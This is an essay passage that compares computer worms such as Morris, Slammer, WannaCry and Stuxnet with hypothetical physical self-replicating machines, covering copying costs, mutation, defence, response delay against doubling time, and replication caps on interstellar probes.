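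If many people owned networked nanofactories, an ordinary worm could spread among the factories and make each one build something harmful, without any factory having to copy itself. This is a good reason to accept the argument in Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* that self-replication is a poor test of how easily a machine could run away or be hijacked.

Many worms also had authors who wanted them to spread. Conficker and WannaCry are evidence about deliberate release, but only weak evidence about whether careful engineers would lose control of a machine they meant to limit. The Xerox PARC and Morris worms are better evidence on that question because their authors meant to limit the copies and failed, though Morris was also breaking into other people's computers.

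Worms make copying look easier than it would be for a physical machine, because copying a program takes almost no resources and the copy is normally exact. A physical replicator has to collect every element it needs, and Freitas estimated that a shortage of sulphur alone could make copying up to 41 times slower. Freitas and Merkle add that a replicator would probably wear out after a finite number of copies.

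Worms may also make physical replicators look more stable than they would be. Nearly all variants of worms have come from people editing the code, but a physical replicator could change without anyone's involvement. Science Frontiers, summarising letters replying to Tipler in *Physics Today*, mentions the objection that radiation in space could alter a probe's programs and therefore its objectives. Most errors would presumably break the machine, but a population could be large enough for the rare exceptions to matter. A trillion of Freitas's smallest nanorobots would weigh less than two milligrams, so a fault that occurred once in a trillion copies could be expected before the population was large enough to see. The Foresight Guidelines recommend encrypting the blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it completely. This would protect against accidental changes but not against deliberate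 changes by someone with the key.

A worm's hosts are nearly identical, so one method of entry works on all of them. Living things, soils and asteroids vary much more. Even bacteria that double in 15 to 20 minutes can digest only certain foods and need suitable temperatures. Freitas therefore saw the highest near-term risk in simple replicators that would eat one uniform, energy-rich material, and gave tyre rubber and the tar in asphalt as the classic example. He estimated that the world's roads contain about 30 trillion kilograms of asphalt. Vehicles would carry the replicators from one stretch of road to the next.

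Defenders can protect a computer from a worm by patching or disconnecting it, but they could not protect a forest or the air from a physical replicator in either way. They could, however, destroy a physical replicator wherever they found it, without needing a password or a computer owner's consent. Freitas expected this to favour defenders, because breaking a complex machine usually takes less energy and material than building one. The advantage would be of little use against distant probes, which no one could reach in time.

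Living organisms are better evidence than worms about energy, wear and mutation because, like physical self-replicating machines, they have to build their copies out of matter. Freitas and Merkle find them reassuring, since people have lived with replicators for thousands of years and depend on crops, yeast and bacteria. Drexler drew the opposite lesson, writing that we "have trouble enough controlling viruses and fruit flies".

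### Response delay and doubling time

If a population of any replicator, whatever it is made of, doubles every *d* units of time and a response takes effect after a delay *D*, the population doubles *D*/*d* times in the meantime, growing by a factor of 2^(*D*/*d*). This assumes that growth stays exponential until then and that the response stops every copy at once.

| Replicator | Delay | Doubling time | Doublings during the delay | Result |
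|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 1 hour | 8.5 seconds | 424 | Far past saturation |
| Freitas's airborne nanorobots | 24 hours | 32 minutes | 45 | Far past full darkness |
| Probes, order to stop only | 100 years | 500 years | 0.2 | 15 percent more probes |
| Probes, report home and order to stop | 200 years | 500 years | 0.4 | 32 percent more probes |

Whether a response is fast enough depends on how long the machines take to double in number, so an hour can be far too slow in one case and a century fast enough in another. Slammer's outbreak took only about 16 doublings, and the airborne nanorobots would need fewer than seven to go from 1 percent of full darkness to 100 percent. The probes in the example are 100 light years away, so a radio signal takes a century each way, but their number would hardly change while it travelled.

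The 500-year doubling time is assumed for the example and could hold only in the early stage. At that rate, one probe would become 300 billion, roughly one for every star in the Galaxy, in about 19,000 years. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy, so the probes could not reach all those stars in that time.

Later growth would depend on travel. Suppose the probes fill a sphere around their home star, and its edge moves outwards at a tenth of the speed of light. An order to stop, sent from the star when the sphere has radius *r*, reaches the edge when the radius is *r*/0.9. If the number of probes is proportional to the volume, it has grown by a factor of (1/0.9)³, or 1.37, by then. This factor is the same for any *r*, so even a very late order would arrive before the number had doubled again.

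All this assumes that the probes respond to the order to stop. As with WannaCry, an order that stops the copies that respond to it leaves any others free to keep spreading. If one probe in a million did not respond, and neither did its descendants, they would need 20 doublings to restore the original number. At 500 years per doubling, that would take 10,000 years. The home civilization could send something to destroy them, but a pursuer no faster than the probes would never catch one that kept moving away.

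A limit built into each probe would need no signal. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* describes a proposal by Alex Ellery of Carleton University to cap the number of replication cycles. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (2022), he calls one such restriction "telomeric", after the ends of chromosomes, which shorten as cells divide. Such a cap could be stronger than Stuxnet's counter if each copy inherited its parent's count instead of starting from zero. With a limit of 38 doublings, one probe could lead to at most 2³⁸, or about 275 billion, probes. But every copying would have to preserve the count, and a single probe whose count reset to zero could start the process again.
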